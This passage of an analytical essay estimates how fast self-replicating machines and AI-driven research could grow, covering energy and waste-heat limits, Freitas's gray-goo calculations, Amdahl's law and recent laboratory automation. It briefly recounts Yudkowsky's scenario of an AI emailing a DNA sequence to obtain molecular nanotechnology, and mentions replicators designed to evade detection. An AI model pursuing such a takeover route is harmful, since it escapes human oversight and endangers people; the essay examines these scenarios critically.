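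Replicators could also build themselves from carbon dioxide in air and water, as algae do. The oceans hold about 35 times as much carbon in dissolved carbon dioxide as living things contain. Carbon dioxide can't serve as fuel, however, so the replicators would need another source of energy. Making a kilogram of diamond from it, for example, takes at least 33 megajoules. These replicators could keep growing after they ran out of living things to eat, but the amount of sunlight they could collect would limit how fast they grew.

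### How many doublings sunlight allows

At 40 watts per square metre, panels on all of the world's land would produce about 6,000 terawatts, which is 333 times today's energy use, or only 8.4 doublings. At one doubling a year, the panels would cover the land in a little over eight years. At one every 16 days, they would cover it in about four and a half months. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* uses 2.3% a year as a typical growth rate for the past century, and at that rate it would take about 250 years.

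The last few doublings would take up nearly all the land. Replacing today's entire energy supply would take about 450,000 square kilometres of solar panels, the area of Sweden. If the panels doubled in area every 16 days, they would go from covering an eighth of the world's land, slightly more than is used for crops, to covering all of it in three doublings, or about seven weeks. People would presumably object well before then, so the practical limit is lower. Covering every ocean with floating panels as well would add fewer than two doublings.

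This ceiling would end exponential growth on Earth, but it would not prevent a fast takeoff. If each robot used a kilowatt, as in Binder's tables, 6,000 terawatts would run six trillion of them, about 750 for each person alive. Even a tenth as many robots would be an enormous increase in physical power.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. The radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet warms until

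absorbed sunlight + waste heat = 4πR²σT⁴

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *T* is the temperature at which it radiates and *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiation. Waste heat is now roughly a ten-thousandth of the sunlight. By Murphy's version of this equation, 1,000 terawatts of nuclear or fusion power would warm the Earth directly by about half a degree, and 6,000 terawatts by about three degrees. If energy use kept rising by 2.3% a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. At one doubling a year, it would take about 14 years.

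Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But dark panels absorb more light than pale sand, so covering deserts with them would still warm the planet.

Murphy doubts that energy use will ever get that high. He expects it to peak, possibly within decades, because fossil fuels drove past growth and are running out. This forecast is reasonable for an economy that depends on fossil fuels, but much less so for one in which robots build solar panels that take only days to generate the energy used to make them.

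80,000 Hours describes waste heat as the hardest physical limit on Earth to engineer around. It would eventually push industry off the planet, perhaps starting with computer chips, which have little need to be on Earth. Sunlight and minerals are more plentiful in space.

### Why faster replicators run hotter

Very fast replicators would have trouble with heat much sooner. Suppose making a kilogram of them releases 100 megajoules of heat. If they copied themselves every 16 days, each kilogram would give off about 70 watts, less than a whole person does. Copying every 100 seconds would raise that to a megawatt, as much as several hundred electric kettles.

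Freitas calculates that, if heat were no problem, a single molecular replicator with a copying time of 100 seconds could turn the carbon in all living things into copies of itself in a little over two hours. The replicators would also have to spread around the world. The wind would take about a month to carry them from one starting point, or about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced ones.

Heat is the stricter limit. The last doubling releases about as much of it as all the earlier ones combined, so Freitas asks how quickly that doubling could happen without pushing the Earth above a given temperature. In his simplified model, the average surface temperature starts at 8°C:

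| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ released per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | About 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

He thinks 100 megajoules per kilogram is the most likely figure for early designs. Such replicators would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the Earth by only about 4°C. Faster replicators would release more heat, so satellites could detect them earlier.

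The heat limit would also end exponential growth early. In the scenario with a 27°C surface, the replicators would reach the limit at about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. After that, their total heat output couldn't rise, so they would add the same mass each day and each doubling would take twice as long as the last. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

A month later, Finney (2000) objected in *Freitas on Gray Goo* that these times depend almost entirely on the assumed 100 megajoules. Anyone who wanted replicators to escape notice would design them to waste less energy, and Freitas himself calculates that plants use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they take up. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve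 it.

Freitas's own figures support the objection. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the replicators' last doubling would release about 5×10^23 joules, but he estimates that burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10^23. Replicators that lived on biomass alone could not produce that much heat. If they released only the energy in their food, his estimate of 20 months would fall to four months or less.

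Freitas's model may also exaggerate the warming because it leaves out the oceans, which could absorb all the energy in living matter and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. Freitas replies that a thin layer of still air would trap much of the heat close to the replicators. The trapped heat would make them easier to find, but it also means the heat limit depends on local winds and water as well as the planet's average temperature.

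Finney also objects that Freitas treats detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy. One defence Freitas describes would use about 10^21 microscopic machines to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney points out that these machines would be among the most advanced imaginable, yet their purpose would be to stop replicators less efficient than grass.

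## The time needed for experiments and a first working replicator

A short doubling time matters only once a working replicator exists. Cutting the doubling time from a week to a day would save about eight months in growing a kilogram of machinery to a billion tonnes. If the first kilogram took ten years to develop, doing that in one year would save nine years. Apart from living things, none of the proposed fast replicators has been built, so building the first one could easily take longer than the copying that follows.

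### From a design to a working machine

The developers of a replicator would probably have to start by measuring things nobody has measured yet, such as how often a particular reaction goes wrong. They would then design the machine, test its parts, build prototypes and find out why the prototypes failed, usually several times. They might also have to invent some of the equipment for this work.

The J. Craig Venter Institute went through these stages to make its minimal cell. Its first design, based mostly on what biologists knew about genes, didn't produce a living cell. The researchers then had to disable genes throughout the genome to see which ones the cell needed. Reaching the final 473-gene version took three rounds of designing, building and testing. In the institute's earlier project, which copied a genome of about a million DNA letters, one missing letter in an essential gene held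 up the work for weeks.

Some tests take a long time no matter how capable the people running them are. Binder's solar film has to last a year outdoors, and the most reliable test is to leave it outside for a year. In that time, an economy that doubled every 16 days would double more than 20 times. Manufacturers test ordinary panels faster by keeping them at 85°C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But this works only if heat and humidity cause the same faults as real weather, and for a new material, someone has to check that outdoors.

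Design can be a very small part of the time needed to develop a new technology. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. Much of the remaining time went to trials in people, which a replicator wouldn't need. But Moderna could work so quickly only because scientists had spent years experimenting on related viruses.

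A true replicator would shorten the last stage, scaling up, because it would make its own copies. One that still needed outside parts would have to wait for ordinary factories to make them.

### How much faster thinking helps

Suppose a share *p* of a project's time goes into work that AI makes *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

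times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the principle with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Unlimited speed |
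|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If half the work is physical, even unlimited thinking speed only doubles the pace.

*How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Anthropic's economists, gives a more detailed estimate, based on an analysis of 207,000 research sessions and a model of how much science a fixed budget could produce. Radar Digital's news report on the study, *Anthropic* (2026), gives the main results. If AI did all the non-physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If AI were widely adopted with its present abilities, output would double in statistics and rise 1.4-fold in chemistry.

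When 40% of the work is physical, the simple formula gives a limit of 2.5. Anthropic's figure is higher, probably because in its model extra analysis can substitute for some laboratory work. The economists present these numbers as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

The date of the first replicator depends on how long one chain of experiments takes. A field can finish more projects a year by running them side by side, even if each project takes as long as before.

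### Fewer and faster experiments

The formula treats the physical work as fixed, but better thinking can change how much of it there is. A project that proceeds in rounds takes roughly

T = n × (t/k + e)

where *n* is the number of rounds, *t* the time people would spend thinking in each round, *k* the speed-up in thinking and *e* the time each experiment takes. Suppose a project needs 30 rounds, each with four weeks of thinking and four weeks of experiments:

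| Changes, each added to those above | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 weeks | – |
| Thinking takes no time | 120 weeks | 2 times |
| 10 rounds instead of 30 | 40 weeks | 6 times |
| Experiments take one week instead of four | 10 weeks | 24 times |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a twofold limit is too pessimistic if AI can also choose experiments better. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to save a lot of time this way. They imagine a civilization of brilliant minds running at 10,000 times human speed, which would soon notice that it was always waiting for results and start working on reducing the wait.

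They argue that sometimes existing data already hold the answer, so no test is needed, and sometimes a faster test is just as reliable. A researcher can also run many quick, unreliable tests at once. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 25 independent tests is right about 98% of the time. This fails when the tests share a fault. If all 25 use a cell that behaves differently from the one in the final product, they will mostly be wrong together.

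Running many trials at once helps most when the designs are nearly right. About one in twenty of the AI-written viral genomes worked, and at that rate 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If only one design in a million worked, reaching the same chance would take about three million attempts.

AI could also build better instruments. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest ordering a single bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to test, or one that responds to radio signals, so that a fast AI wouldn't have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. Either bacterium would be difficult to engineer, and some prototypes would fail.

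Their boldest suggestion is to skip the test and build a device that works whichever of the ten most likely answers is true. They point out that engineers designed GPS satellites to be able to keep time with or without Einstein's correction. This is easy when only one fact is in doubt. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a single design can cover them all only if it can deal with each question separately.

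Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are weaker than their general argument. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year plan, and its researchers used improved methods to map most of the genome in the last two years. This shows that people can remove a bottleneck, but the project still took 13 years. They also note that engineers think much harder before launching a space probe than before releasing software, because they can't easily try again. But those engineers also spend years testing the probe's parts on the ground.

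Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that designing nanotechnology is mostly a problem of thought and that a superintelligence wouldn't need a long period of testing. But they concede that a first idea for a very new and complex design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere".

### Facts that someone has to measure

The opposing view is that AI, however intelligent, could gather facts about the physical world only as fast as experiments allowed. Suppose the stability of a molecular machine inside a cell depends on the exact proportions of two substances in the cell's membrane, and nobody has measured those proportions accurately enough. Someone would then have to measure them. Mathematics needs no such measurements, and AI research can get most of its data from computers, so a very fast software explosion might be followed by much slower progress in everything physical.

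*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* also argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Learning more from each example wouldn't solve this, because in most cases the relevant data don't exist. AI would have to get them through slow and expensive use in the real world.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people underestimate how much a good thinker can learn from little data. Their example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which they say waited eight years for a test on new observations. The wait hardly mattered, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The history supports their argument even more strongly than they suggest. They presumably count the eight years from 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight by the Sun. He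 corrected the figure in 1915 by improving his theory, before anyone had managed to measure the bending.

But gravity follows one law everywhere, whereas a cell has thousands of different parts, and much of their behavior depends on accidents of evolution. It seems unlikely that anyone could deduce what 149 unfamiliar genes do from a few observations and a lot of thought.

AI could in principle calculate such things from the known laws of physics, but simulating every atom is far too slow. Such a simulation usually advances about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at a time, so following an *E. coli* cell through the 20 minutes it takes to divide would need 6×10^17 steps. Each step depends on the previous one, so the steps must run in order. The fastest specialised computers take about a microsecond per step even for systems much smaller than a cell, and at that speed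 the simulation would take 19,000 years.

Simpler models run much faster but need measurements. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated a minimal cell by tracking its chemical reactions instead of every atom, using reaction rates that biologists had measured or estimated.

AI's greatest success in biology also depended on earlier experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about half a century. It has since produced more than 200 million predictions, which Forethought compares to millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs have come more in fields with plenty of well-organised data than in those with the most sophisticated physical models. So prediction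 can replace a huge number of experiments, but usually after people have done many similar ones.

Protein folding was also the first step in an old scenario of Yudkowsky's. An AI solves the folding problem, emails a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order, and has molecular nanotechnology a few days after the proteins arrive. AI can now predict the shapes of most proteins fairly well and design new ones, but nobody has come close to completing the remaining steps. This suggests that folding was a smaller part of the problem than the scenario implied, though it doesn't refute the scenario, because a superintelligence might manage what human researchers with good tools have not.

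A designer could avoid depending on some unknown facts by choosing machines that are easy to predict. Drexler designed computers out of sliding diamond rods because they were easier for him to analyse than electronic ones, though he didn't expect them to be the best possible computers. Stiff, dry machines of this kind should need fewer experiments than engineered cells. But the first tools for making them would probably come from proteins and cells, so the early steps would probably still need many rounds of experiments.

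### AI in laboratories in 2025 and 2026

AI already seems to produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that for 44% of the scientists surveyed, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's work.

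The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. A growing backlog doesn't mean that laboratories have slowed down, since scientists may be running more experiments than before but coming up with ideas even faster. Still, a growing backlog is what one would expect if AI mainly speeds up thinking. If physical work took 40% of a project's time and AI doubled the speed of everything else, physical work would take 57% of the shortened project.

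Records of AI use are consistent with this. In Anthropic's study, gathering data took up 28.6% of research time but only about 12% of Claude sessions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but these scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT research plan.

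Automated laboratories could shorten the physical work. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described a robotic chemistry laboratory that takes measurements every half second while conditions change, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. In the same time, it collected at least ten times as much data as their earlier method. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of improvement in mind.

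In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six large rounds instead of a long series of small experiments, and the cost of making one protein fell by 40%. But GPT-5 was adjusting a known process with a result that is simple to measure, which is much easier than finding out why a new kind of machine doesn't work.

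Automation can also produce mistakes quickly. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none was a new material. The robots made the samples quickly, but identifying them still took human experts.

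AI can also reduce the time needed to set up a laboratory. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared way for AI agents to operate microscopes, robot arms and other instruments. Anthropic says that connecting such equipment now takes minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, and that agents can run experiments around the clock and sometimes recover from hardware errors unaided. This would save a lot of time when developers had to rearrange their equipment for each prototype, but it wouldn't make cells grow or materials age any faster.

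Most laboratory work is still hard to automate. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that robots can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive, which limits how many experiments anyone can run at once today, though the expense may not matter to a developer with billions of dollars.

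### Estimating one technology at a time

Forethought thinks these obstacles probably wouldn't prevent a century of technological progress from happening within a decade. One reason is that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of it in medicine and particle physics. Another is that AI could make better use of scarce equipment by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the best experiments and analysing the results.

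The first reason doesn't help with replicators, because rapid progress in mathematics can't make up for a missing chemical reaction. Forethought also allows for the delays by assuming that AI research effort would have to grow ten times as much as it otherwise would. But if extra thinking can't replace some of the physical work, no increase in research effort will be enough.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It quotes Cotra, who expects that superhuman AIs would probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI finds the first half of such forecasts, a rapid improvement in AI, quite plausible. The second half, the rapid development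 of new technologies, assumes that the main obstacle is a shortage of excellent workers.

Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology and defining it exactly, for instance a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies. Researchers would then state their assumptions about AI, including how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. They would estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need, and check how the estimate changes with the assumptions.

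Epoch AI argues that weaker assumptions can be informative even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, people would know which further abilities a forecast of fast development depends on.

Another objection is that such forecasts never work. Epoch AI points to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. It admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky was right about what was possible, but this kind of calculation couldn't have told him how many engines would explode during development. The German V-2, which became the first rocket to reach space, failed on its first two launches.

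A useful estimate for a replicator would therefore need to include the number of rounds of testing, the shortest time each test could take, and the equipment needed for the first prototype. Binder's solar study is the only public example Epoch AI can think of that resembles Epoch AI's proposal. It mainly estimates how fast a finished system could grow and does not establish how long the first durable film would take to develop.
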